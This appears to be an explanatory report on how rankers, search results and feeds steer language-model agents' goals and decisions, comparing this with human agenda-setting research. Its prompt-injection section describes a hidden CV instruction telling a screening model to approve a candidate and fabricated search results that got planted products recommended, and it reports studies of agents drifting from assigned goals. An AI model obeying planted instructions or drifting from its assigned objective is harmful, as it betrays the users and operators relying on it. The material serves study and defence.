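# How retrieval ranking and feed ordering can steer an agent's goals

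## How an agent's reading is chosen and what counts as steering its goals

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching, buying or posting, to complete a task. It usually sees only a small part of the relevant information. Another system, called a ranker here, selects and orders what the agent sees. The ranker may be a search engine, a document retriever, a social feed, or a store of notes from the agent's earlier work. Its output goes into the agent's context, which is all the text the model is given when it produces its next output.

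Suppose a company tells an agent to "look after" its shopping app. Each morning the agent retrieves a ranked list of recent customer complaints and starts on the one at the top. Nobody at the company asked for that particular repair. The agent chose it because the instruction was broad and the complaint was ranked first.

Commercial products already work much like this. Ona's *10x engineer* is a template for a coding agent that runs at 9 a.m. on weekdays, takes the highest-priority issue from a team's backlog, writes and tests the change, and opens a draft for a person to review. Sonar offers an agent that scans a company's code on a schedule, selects the highest-priority problems and proposes fixes. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains how users can set a coding agent to run hourly, daily or weekly on a standing prompt. A person may have chosen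 the priority labels in a backlog, but a complaint list may be sorted by a similarity score that nobody at the company has looked at.

### From the task to the action

Models usually receive outside documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a collection and places them in the model's context, and the model answers from them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides this process into stages, and the complaint-reading agent goes through much the same ones.

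An agent's reading is chosen starting from a task, such as "look after the app", which makes a poor search query. The agent, or the software around it (its harness), turns the task into a query such as "serious complaints this week". Some systems write several versions, including paraphrases, sub-questions and even a made-up answer that serves as search text. A retriever then compares the query with the stored complaints. Keyword methods give higher scores to texts that share words with the query, especially rare words. Embedding methods turn each text into a long list of numbers and measure the angle between the lists, so "charged twice" can match "duplicate payment". A slower, more accurate model then rescores and sorts the wide pool of candidates. The system keeps the top k items, removes duplicates and pastes what remains into the context in some order. The model writes its answer or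 takes its action only after these steps.

In the textbook's sample program, the retriever returns 200 candidates, and the program passes eight of them to the model. The other 192 also matched the query well enough to be retrieved, but the model's input doesn't indicate that they exist.

What an agent recalls of its earlier work can also depend on a ranker. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) models memory retrieval in three steps: a language model expands the query, a search algorithm produces a list of candidates, and a language model reranks that list down to ten items.

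Agents that search the web repeat this loop many times. In the formal description given in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the agent at each step either issues a set of queries or stops and answers. Each query returns a ranked list of results, with a web address, a title, a short snippet and sometimes the page text. What the agent reads in one round shapes what it searches for in the next. The agent may also have to choose which results to open from the list the ranker has ordered. In the experiments in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), it sees only a nine-word teaser for each document and must use part of a fixed budget to read the whole text.

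### What the cut-off does

The cut-off at the top k can exclude an item over a very small difference in score and ignore a very large one. Suppose a system scores five complaints and passes the top three to the agent. The fourth is left out even if it scored just below the third, while the first and third are both passed on however far apart their scores are.

| Rank | Complaint | Score | Reaches the agent? |
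|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark mode switches itself off | 0.842 | Yes |
| 2 | App is slow to open | 0.829 | Yes |
| 3 | Export fails on older phones | 0.812 | Yes |
| 4 | Card charged twice for one order | 0.811 | No |
| 5 | Logo looks dated | 0.640 | No |

The text about the double charge misses the cutoff by 0.001, so the agent never sees it. It scores 0.171 higher than the complaint about the logo, but that makes no difference because both are excluded. The score measures how well a text matches the query, not how much the problem matters.

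Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows that two neighbouring results can swap places when a disturbance changes the difference between their scores by more than the gap separating them. The gap between the third and fourth items is 0.001, so a small change in the query, a different way of splitting documents or a different embedding model could each be enough to swap them. Lopez Fune also shows that the scores of random texts crowd together as embeddings get longer, with a spread of roughly 1/√m for an embedding of m numbers. That spread is about 0.036 for 768 numbers and 0.018 for 3,072, both common sizes. The supporting experiments used synthetic vectors rather than embeddings of real text, so they establish the geometry but don't show how often such swaps happen in real systems.

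Rounding is a more mundane cause. To save computing power, many systems store scores in a 16-bit format called BF16, whose values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. In that format, 0.812 and 0.811 both become 0.8125, so the two complaints tie. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that mainstream evaluation software breaks such ties by something arbitrary, such as document number, before it truncates the list. For one reranking model, a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality could vary by 25.59 points on average depending on how the ties were broken. Doing only the last scoring step at higher precision cut that variation to 1.13 points. The other four models in the test varied by less than five points even without this change, so the first model was an unusually bad case. The paper also measured only the rankings, not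 how an agent acts on them.

### Selection and order

A selection effect is a change in an agent's behaviour caused by which items the ranker includes. An order effect is a change caused by rearranging the same items. Everyday ranking changes tend to alter both which items are included and their order. For example, if the double charge moves from fourth place to third, it enters the context and pushes the export problem out. If it moves to first, it also shifts the other items down.

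To separate the effect of order from the effect of selection, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Xiao and Yu test order with a first page of three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral, and swap only the positions of the two non-neutral documents. To test selection, Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, draws one-sided sets of posts from a single pool, matched for how strong their opinions are and how heated their language is, and finds that the choice of set can shift a susceptible model's decision.

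The effects of ordering and selection are easiest to separate when the model reads everything it receives. If an agent opens only the first two of ten results, their order also determines what it reads.

### Three things a ranker could steer

"Steering an agent's goals" could mean several things, all of which could happen in the complaint case. The ranking could affect which tasks the agent takes up, so that it works on dark mode this morning and never gets to the double charge. It could affect which option the agent picks within a fixed task, such as which payment library to use once somebody has told it to repair the checkout. Or it could affect the objective the agent pursues. After months of complaint lists, the agent might work to reduce the number of complaints, regardless of the effect on the app.

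Most experiments measure which option an agent chooses within a fixed task. Usman asks models to make six workplace decisions, each with three set answers ranging from office-centred to remote. Xiao and Yu ask questions with one correct answer. Chen and colleagues check whether an agent recommends a product that an attacker has planted. In each study the researchers supply the task, so the ranking can change only the outcome. According to *TIDE* (2026), studies of agents typically presume a task already specified by a user request, an issue description or a failing test.

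There is less research on how agents choose what to work on. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 cases in which the agent must find the problem as part of the task, and the best systems of late 2025 succeeded on no more than 40% of them. The benchmark measures ability, not how a ranking would affect the agent's choice of problem. The design in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) is closer to the complaint case. The agent receives a user's last five actions, the current one, and a list of the files and other items that a ranker scored highest, sorted by score. It uses this input to decide what task to propose, or to abstain.

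Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the objective it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and used the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to set a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received news stories and emails that encouraged profit-seeking but contained no instruction to change goals. The researchers inferred each agent's goal from its trades and made no claim about its inner states. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in a baseline run without this pressure, and 60% under pressure, gets a drift score of 0.2. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, all but the oldest kept to the assigned goal, although several drifted after taking over from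 a weaker agent that had already drifted. These studies provide a way to detect a changed objective, but neither varied a ranking, so they offer no evidence that rankers cause such changes.

Menon and colleagues distinguish an instrumental goal, which serves some further aim, from the true goal it serves. For an agent that looks after an app, fixing dark mode is an instrumental goal, and a ranker that swaps it for another repair changes the day's work but not the true goal. To count as a change in the true goal, the effect would have to be more persistent, for instance by continuing after the agent got a balanced list again. The distinction is less clear when the instruction is as loose as "look after". The company never said what looking after the app involves, so a year of repairs chosen from the top of a list ends up defining it in practice.

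### When influence is a fault

An agent that ignored its reading would be useless, so influence alone proves nothing wrong. Each lever needs its own test.

The test for order is whether rearranging the same evidence changes an agent's conclusions. It shouldn't, because of how probabilities combine. Suppose an agent gives even odds that a payment bug is real. One report multiplies those odds by four, and another halves them. The result is 2 to 1 whichever report comes first, because multiplication gives the same product in either order. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general version for a rational receiver and independent sources. Overlapping sources make the calculation more complicated, but a rational reader still reaches the same belief in either order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures order effects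 by taking the belief a model states when a given piece of evidence comes first and subtracting its average belief when the same piece comes later. A result reliably different from zero is a bias.

According to *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), the test applies only where the order of items should not matter. Order does matter in an error log, where the sequence of entries carries meaning, and in a list sorted by severity, where the agent is right to start at the top. Search results are harder to classify. A high rank is some evidence that a page is relevant, but as Xiao and Yu write, "appearing first does not make a document more reliable."

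Selection calls for a different standard, because different evidence should lead to different conclusions. Usman argues that retrieval is meant to let agents update on relevant evidence, and that the problem is treating a skewed selector's output as representative. Suppose 20 of 200 complaints concern billing, but six of the top eight do. An agent that reads those eight is right to report billing failures, but wrong to report that most complaints are about billing, because billing accounts for 75% of the top eight and only 10% of all complaints.

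This fault is hard to see from outside. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes that an agent writing a long research report can faithfully summarise what it read and still reach a different conclusion from the one the available documents support. Detecting the gap requires a reference pool, some record of what the agent could have read. The paper also proposes a statistical correction that uses the logged probability of each document's selection, but the basic version recovers the pool's average only if every document had some chance of being selected. A hard cut-off after the top three complaints gives the fourth no chance. A representative sample isn't always useful, though. An agent looking up the refund period needs the one page that states it.

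### How this differs from prompt injection

Security researchers already study prompt injection, another way for retrieved text to redirect an agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in external content to try to make a model do something the user did not ask for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and receives both as text to continue.

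Planted falsehoods can steer an agent even when they contain no instructions. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with hidden instructions and with fabricated search results. Hidden instructions got the attacker's product recommended in 0.3% of cases on average, while three fabricated results that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%. A model's resistance to hidden instructions evidently does not protect it from false content.

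Ranking can steer an agent without commands or false statements. Every complaint on the list can be genuine, accurately worded and relevant, and the agent can still spend the year on dark mode. Usman observes that a filter has no malicious string to remove. The cause may be a scoring formula that somebody tuned for another purpose, with no attacker involved.

Research has found that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than what they think of them. If the same is true of agents, a ranker will influence which problems an agent takes up more than what it concludes about them.

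## What agenda-setting research found about people

Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues an audience considers important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the best-known description of it in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963), writing that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. By then American researchers had spent two decades studying the power of propaganda, and had mostly found that it reinforced opinions people already held. Cohen's remark pointed them towards the media's effect on which issues people thought about.

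### The Chapel Hill study

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They interviewed 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, reasoning that these voters would be the most open to campaign news. Each voter named the main problems the government should work on, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw then ranked issues on the voters' agenda by the share of voters who named them.

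To measure the media's agenda, McCombs and Shaw collected campaign coverage from nine news sources that served the town, including newspapers, magazines and television networks. They sorted the stories by issue and counted major and minor stories separately. A story was major if it was long or appeared in a prominent position, such as at the top of the front page or among the first three stories in a newscast.

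Coverage and voters' concerns correlated at 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Both figures are based on only five issues and on totals for the whole sample, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Many voters named the issues that got heavy coverage, but the totals can't show that any particular voter picked up a concern from the news.

A single survey also can't show whether coverage caused public concern. Editors may have covered what they thought their readers cared about, or events such as the Vietnam War may have driven both coverage and concern. Ray Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) provided some evidence against the second explanation. It found that public concern during the decade tracked the amount of coverage in news magazines, and that coverage of Vietnam and urban riots peaked a year or more before the events did.

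Later studies found a weaker link than the one in Chapel Hill. Luo, Burley and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from 1972 to 2015 in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.49 between news coverage of issues and how important people thought those issues were. Differences in coverage were therefore associated with roughly a quarter of the variation in perceived importance (0.49² ≈ 0.24). The correlation does not show how much of that variation the coverage caused.

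### Experiments that altered the news

To establish cause, researchers had to control the coverage. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this with residents of New Haven, Connecticut. On four consecutive days, participants watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive, always in the middle of the broadcast. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems the day before the first viewing and the day after the last.

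In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in US defence, and 15 people saw no defence stories. The first group ranked defence sixth of the eight problems beforehand and second afterwards. The control group's ranking of defence didn't change. In a second experiment, with 44 people, each of three groups saw extra coverage of a different problem. Pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw pollution stories, and defence from sixth to fourth among those who saw defence stories.

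The stories about inflation had no such effect. Before watching, participants had already rated inflation's importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for an increase.

The newscasts produced what this report calls a selection effect, because the researchers changed which stories people saw but didn't change the top of the broadcast. The groups were tiny, so the estimates of how much people shifted are rough. Iyengar and colleagues also thought that "stunningly successful" overstated the evidence available at the time.

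The researchers also examined why the stories changed people's ratings of a problem's importance. The more objections participants listed to the stories, the less their ratings rose (a correlation of −0.40), and those who knew most about politics raised the most objections. Participants who recalled more of the stories did not raise their ratings more, as would be expected if coverage made a problem seem more important by making people remember more about it.

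King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, used the method outside the laboratory. They recruited 48 mostly small US media outlets and organised them into groups of two to five. Each group agreed to publish stories on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks with similar expected news and randomly chose which week the stories would run. Because the timing was random, editors following public concern could not explain a difference between the weeks.

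The stories increased Twitter discussion of the policy area by 13,166 posts over the week, which is about 62.7% of one day's normal volume, or about 9% of a week's. The study shows that coverage changes what people discuss in public, which is related to what they consider important but isn't the same thing.

### Priming

News can also change the standards by which people judge their leaders. Iyengar and colleagues called this priming. Suppose a president handles a foreign crisis well and the economy badly. If the news focuses on the crisis, voters may give the president a higher overall rating without changing their minds about either performance.

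The New Haven experiments tested this by asking participants to rate President Carter's handling of each problem and his performance overall. If coverage primes an issue, the two ratings should match more closely among people who saw that coverage. In the second experiment they did, for all three issues:

| Issue | Correlation with overall rating, heavy coverage | Correlation with overall rating, little or no coverage |
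|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Inflation coverage had not made participants think inflation more important, but inflation still counted for more when they judged Carter. These correlations are imprecise because each heavily exposed group had only about 15 people. The first experiment's results were mixed, with defence coverage strengthening the link with Carter's overall rating but weakening the link with ratings of his competence.

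### Search results

Search results are ordered, as a newscast is, but their order also affects what people go on to read. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave participants a mock search engine with web pages about two candidates for prime minister. Everyone had access to the same pages, but one group saw those favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw those favouring the second at the top, and a control group saw a mixture.

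The biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a close replication of the work, the shift reached 80% in some demographic groups. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and they shifted further on average than the rest.

The percentages in this line of research are easy to misread. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, which reports similar experiments on the order of YouTube videos, defines its main measure as the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. The first experiment produced an increase of 51.5%. In a group of 100 people who began evenly split, that would raise the favoured candidate's supporters from 50 to about 76, a net shift of about a quarter of the group rather than half.

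These effects are much larger than those the newscasts produced, and they are on stance. Two features of the search experiments help to explain them. The American participants chose between Australian politicians whom few of them knew, so nearly all their information about the candidates came from the search results. Epstein and Robertson found a smaller shift among Indian voters during a real election. The researchers also sorted the whole list by which candidate each page favoured, a much stronger slant than an ordinary ranking would have.

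The experiments do not isolate the effect of order, because participants chose which of the 30 pages to open, and people tend to open the top results.

### Selection, order and labels in a news aggregator

An experiment in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments* (Bryanov, 2023) comes close to separating the effects that matter for agents. In it, 785 Americans saw screenshots that imitated Google News and then named the country's most important problems. The headlines weren't clickable, so participants could learn which issues were in the news but very little about why they mattered.

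The first test changed which issues appeared. Each participant saw 24 headlines, with either six about abortion and none about drugs, or the other way round. Afterwards, 10.8% of participants named the issue they had seen, and 4.6% named the one left out. The difference was statistically significant, though nearly nine in ten participants did not name the issue they had seen.

The second test kept both issues in the feed and changed their order. Participants saw a technology feed of eight headlines, with four about AI regulation above four about cybersecurity, or the reverse. The order made almost no difference overall. About 32% of participants named the issue at the top and 31% the issue at the bottom. Cybersecurity remained the more common concern even among people who saw AI regulation first.

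Bryanov also varied the label above the feed. Participants saw "top stories", "most viewed", or "recommended", the last with a note that other users had recommended the stories as important. The label changed the results in both tests. Bryanov scored each issue from 0 to 1 by its place on a participant's list, then subtracted the neglected issue's score from the promoted issue's. In the selection test, the average gap was 0.072 under "top stories" and 0.027 under the two user-based labels. In the order test, it was 0.074 under "top stories" and slightly negative under the other labels.

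Bryanov's explanation is that people sometimes let whoever they think made the selection judge what is important, which researchers call agenda cueing. A reader sees that an issue gets a lot of coverage, assumes editors chose it because it matters, and adopts that priority without reading the arguments. In the selection test, the effect was strongest among people who saw "top stories" and believed that journalists choose stories by importance.

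Another possible explanation for the weak result for order is that Google News doesn't list its headlines strictly by importance, so participants may not have taken a high position as a sign of anything. The experiment therefore can't show that order is harmless when readers know that somebody has ranked the list.

### Social feeds

Social media feeds add, remove and reorder posts, usually all at once. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample had 4,965 people. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and it cut news organisations' share of posts from about 27% to 11%.

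Gauthier and colleagues measured issue priorities and attitudes separately. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved both:

- Issue priorities shifted towards those that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how far people's answers typically differ from the average).
- Attitudes to current events shifted by similar amounts. Views on the war in Ukraine moved 0.12 standard deviations in a pro-Kremlin direction, and the belief that investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 0.08.
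- Party identification and hostility between the parties, which the researchers combined in one measure, did not move.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these outcomes for people who were already used to it. This may be partly because people who switched to the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, and users kept following the accounts they had chosen after the algorithm was off. The researchers caution that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the surveys missed.

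Other recent feed experiments studied how people feel about their political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.

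*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Some moved constructive posts up, and others added news or posts with cross-party appeal. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but their news knowledge did not improve.

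William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky with 2,000 users around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). A feed that ranked posts by expected engagement raised the amount of political and morally outraged content by roughly 37% before the vote and nearly 80% after it. The feed also made people see their own network as more hostile to the other side, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

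### Objections to the agenda-setting account

The oldest objection to agenda-setting research is that the public sets the media's agenda. The randomised studies show that coverage can change public concern and discussion, but they don't rule out influence in the other direction, which does occur in ordinary use. For example, posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was showing people what earlier readers had responded to. A simple correlation between a feed's content and its users' concerns would reflect both directions of influence.

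Personal experience also limits the influence of news coverage. People notice rising prices without watching the news, but most know about defence readiness only from the media. Harold Zucker (1978) found that coverage predicted public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy but not about unemployment, crime or the cost of living. The New Haven result for inflation fits this pattern, although the explanation could instead be that ratings were already near the maximum.

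People also differ in how much they need the news to tell them what matters. Agenda-setting researchers call this the need for orientation, and it is high when a subject seems relevant to someone who is uncertain about it. McCombs and Shaw deliberately chose such voters for their Chapel Hill study, so it probably overstated the effect on the general public. *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (University of Kansas, 2018) describes a comparison of 16 countries, which found that the strength of agenda-setting varied with age, education and political ideology, and with national conditions such as media freedom.

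The most damaging objection is to Cohen's distinction itself, because what people think often changes along with what they think about. The X experiment moved priorities and attitudes by about the same amount. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid young Americans to keep up with a set of progressive creators for about five months. The participants' policy views moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to those of people who followed non-political creators. Attention also affects opinion through priming. The field's founders broadened the theory too. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe its expansion from the prominence of issues to the prominence of particular attributes of an issue or candidate, which can easily favour one side.

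A defender of Cohen can reply that the attitudes that changed were mostly about recent events or unfamiliar people, while party identification stayed stable. That seems right, but it changes Cohen's claim. A view's resistance to coverage can be predicted at least as well from how settled it is as from whether it is a priority or an opinion.

### Four predictions for agents

If agents respond to rankers in the way people respond to the media, experiments on agents should find the following.

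1. Surfaced items get taken up. An agent with a broad instruction to look after an app should work on the complaints it receives and neglect equally serious ones that the ranker left out. The prediction fails if the agent works from its own view of what matters, or goes looking for what is missing.

2. Attention moves more than stance. A different list should change which complaint the agent works on more than it changes the agent's opinion about, say, whether customers deserve refunds. The human evidence for this prediction is the weakest of the four. A fair test would measure both outcomes in the same experiment, since a large change in one study and a small change in another may only reflect different lists.

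3. Effects are larger where the reader has no settled view. A ranking should have more influence on a choice between two unfamiliar payment libraries than on a question the model already answers confidently without any documents. By the same reasoning, a vague instruction should leave more room for the ranking than a precise one.

4. A rank label matters by itself. Calling a list "top issues" should change what the agent does even when the items and their order stay the same. To test this, an experimenter would hold the list fixed and vary only the description above it.

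### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People skim newscasts and skip search results, so some of the effect of rank on them comes from what they never read. A model usually receives everything the software places in its context, so for an agent, that part of the effect should appear mainly when it has to choose which results to open.

The outcomes differ too. In the newscast experiments, researchers asked participants, who had no task beyond watching, for their opinions. An agent normally has a task, and the outcome to measure is what it does. A person can rate pollution as the country's second most important problem without doing anything about it, but an agent that picks a complaint from a list may rewrite code right away.

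Averages can also hide how much an effect varies between people. In Bryanov's selection test, only about one person in ten named the promoted issue. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so if they receive the same list, they may well favour the same item. A weakness that would affect a minority of human readers could then affect nearly every deployment at once.

A label such as "top stories" influences people partly because of what they believe about editors and search companies. A model learns its response to such labels in training, and the label it is given may be an accurate description written by the system's developer.

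The biggest difference between people and agents is how long a concern lasts. Iyengar and colleagues still found higher ratings a day after the last newscast, and X users kept the accounts they had followed. An agent's concern may last no longer than its context. If the software clears the context overnight, an agent that spent Monday on dark mode won't remember on Tuesday that it cared about it. It may work on dark mode again, but only because the ranker has put the same complaint at the top. An observer could mistake this for a lasting change of goal. Giving the agent a balanced list would show whether its goal had changed, provided it hasn't saved its old priorities in notes that it will read the next day.

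## Choosing which items the agent sees

Suppose an agent gives even odds that a new checkout page is losing orders, and its ranker shows it five complaints. Each complaint is twice as likely to appear if the page is losing orders as if it isn't. If the five are a fair sample of what customers wrote, the agent should double its odds five times, to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

Now suppose the agent knows that the ranker would have shown five such complaints whether or not the checkout was faulty, because any large pile contains a few and the ranker selects them. The complaints are still true, but they are not evidence of a fault, so the agent's odds should stay even.

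Both answers come from the same rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(seeing these items if the claim is true) / P(seeing these items if the claim is false)

The fraction is 32 for the fair sample and 1 for the slanted list. An agent that reaches odds of 32 to 1 after the fair sample has learned from its evidence, but if it reaches the same odds after the slanted list, the ranker has steered it.

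Most agents don't know how their ranker chooses items, and even a slight suspicion that it is slanted should make a large difference to what they conclude. Suppose a randomly chosen complaint blames the checkout two times in three if the checkout is faulty, and one time in three if it isn't. An agent that starts at even odds and sees five complaints, all blaming the checkout, should raise the odds of a fault to 32 to 1 if it is sure the ranker picks at random. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the ranker always returns five complaints blaming the checkout, the odds should rise only to (0.9 × 32/243 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 1/243 + 0.1), or about 2.1 to 1. The difference is large because a random ranker would rarely return five such complaints, even with a faulty checkout (13% of the time), while a slanted one always does.

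This problem is older than language models. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on probability and persuasion, describes a clever arguer who is paid to sell a box and may say only true things about it, but chooses which ones. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* considers a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter picked those three flips in advance, the odds that the coin favours heads are 8 to 1. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. A listener who knows the reporting rule can correct for it, but true statements can badly mislead a listener who is wrong about the rule.

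### One pool, two feeds

In the October 2026 version of the workplace study, Usman starts with a balanced pool of 100 posts about remote work. The agent scrolls through a feed for ten turns, seeing five posts per turn. It likes, shares or skips each post and gives a short reason. Its recent reactions stay in the context. After 50 posts, it answers a question with fixed wording, such as whether a company should bring everyone back to the office, split the week or go fully remote.

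The ranker's choice of posts is the only thing that differs between the two main conditions. Usman measures its effect with a contrast:

contrast = share choosing remote work after office-leaning posts − share choosing it after remote-leaning posts

A negative contrast means the agent followed its feed. For Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the choice of posts changed 34 of 50 decisions in that direction, so the contrast is −0.68. Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, showed no significant effect.

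Usman also kept the posts the same and changed only their order. The difference was −0.06 (three decisions in 50) and was not significant. In this design, Llama responded to which posts it saw, and any effect of their order was too small to detect.

Llama responded to its feed much as if the posts were a fair sample of the pool. It had no access to the rest of the pool, so it had no direct way to find out that the opposite view was just as common there. A careful reader might still have become suspicious after ten turns of one-sided posts.

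The effect persisted when Usman presented the material as retrieved documents instead of a social media feed. The model and question pairs that moved most in the feed also tended to move most in the document version; the rank correlation was 0.750 (1 would mean an identical ranking). A developer who finds that a feed easily sways a model therefore has some reason to expect the same problem in a document-retrieval system.

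More capable models were harder to influence. Usman tested three tiers of model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on six workplace decisions each, and none of the 18 contrasts after the full reading was significant. The largest was −0.40, for both the Sol and Luna tiers, on the question about employee performance. These results don't rule out an effect. Thirteen of the 18 contrasts were negative, five were zero and none was positive, a pattern that a weak effect in a small sample could produce. However, the 13 are not independent of one another, because each run answered all six questions.

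### What the revision took back

The earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, reported a broader effect. It compared a random mixture of ordinary posts with a feed of posts that a language model had written to argue for returning to the office. Llama chose remote work in all 20 runs after the ordinary posts and in 10 of 20 after the persuasive feed. Gemma's count fell from eight to zero.

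Those two feeds differed in more than selection, because the persuasive posts came from a separate pool and may have been better argued. When Usman drew both feeds from one matched pool, the choice of posts still swayed Llama but not Gemma, and the revised paper withdrew the claim that Gemma was also susceptible.

The earlier version also proposed that a one-sided feed can tip a decision the model is unsure about but can't change a firm default. That fits the prediction from human research that coverage matters most where people have no settled view. But some of the paper's results are hard to reconcile with the proposal. Gemma recommended a universal basic income in none of 20 runs after the ordinary feed, which looks like a firm default, but in 19 of 20 after the persuasive feed. It also refused to relax a company's access controls in all 20 runs after the ordinary feed, and the persuasive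 feed didn't change that. The proposal can't be tested if defaults are classified as firm or movable only after seeing which ones moved.

The early results are also noisy. Usman varied the number of persuasive posts in each batch of five. Llama chose remote work in 20 of 20 runs with zero or one persuasive post, 18 with two, and 13 with five. In the main experiment, which had used the same all-persuasive feed, Llama chose remote work in 10 runs.

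### A five-document test

The revised paper adds a short test for predicting which decisions a feed would move, which the proposal about defaults lacked. Usman calls it a counterfactual evidence audit. The tester picks a decision the agent will face and gives the model five documents that favour one answer, then asks the same question in a fresh context with five documents that favour another. If the answers differ reliably between the two sets, the audit flags the decision as one a ranker could probably move. The test needs only a few short prompts, while each run of the full experiment needs ten turns of scrolling.

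Usman compared the audit with the full experiment in 18 cells, each pairing a model with a decision. The size of the shift in the audit was a good predictor of its size after the long feed (rank correlation 0.855). The audit's results as a yes-or-no test were as follows.

| | Full feed moved the decision | Full feed did not |
|---|---|---|
| Audit flagged it | 9 | 0 |
| Audit did not flag it | 4 | 5 |

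All nine of the audit's flags were right. This perfect precision is encouraging but rests on few cases. An audit whose flags were right only 72% of the time would still get all nine right about once in 20 attempts.

The audit caught only nine of the 13 decisions that the feed could move, a sensitivity of 0.692. It passed the other four as safe, along with five that were safe, so a clean result was right only 56% of the time. Five documents may be too few to shift a model that 50 posts would move. A clean result also applies only to the question as the tester worded it. In earlier experiments, Usman had found that small changes to the format of the final question could hide or reveal a feed's effect. A developer can use the audit to find decisions that need protection, but not to certify that an agent is safe.

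Asking the agent what influenced it cannot replace such a test. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama 3.1-70B which of the documents it had read would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to find the true answer. The model named the right document on 26% of questions, compared with the roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question.

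### Apparent agreement in search results

A ranker can also give an agent a skewed sample because somebody has added material to the collection it searches. SearchGEO, a test framework published by Chen and colleagues in June 2026, measures how often agents recommend a product planted this way. It covers 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of manipulated results, for 308 cases per model.

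The 13 models recommended the planted product in 0% to 31.4% of their answers to manipulated searches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate. The rate depended more on the model than on the subject of the question or the type of manipulation.

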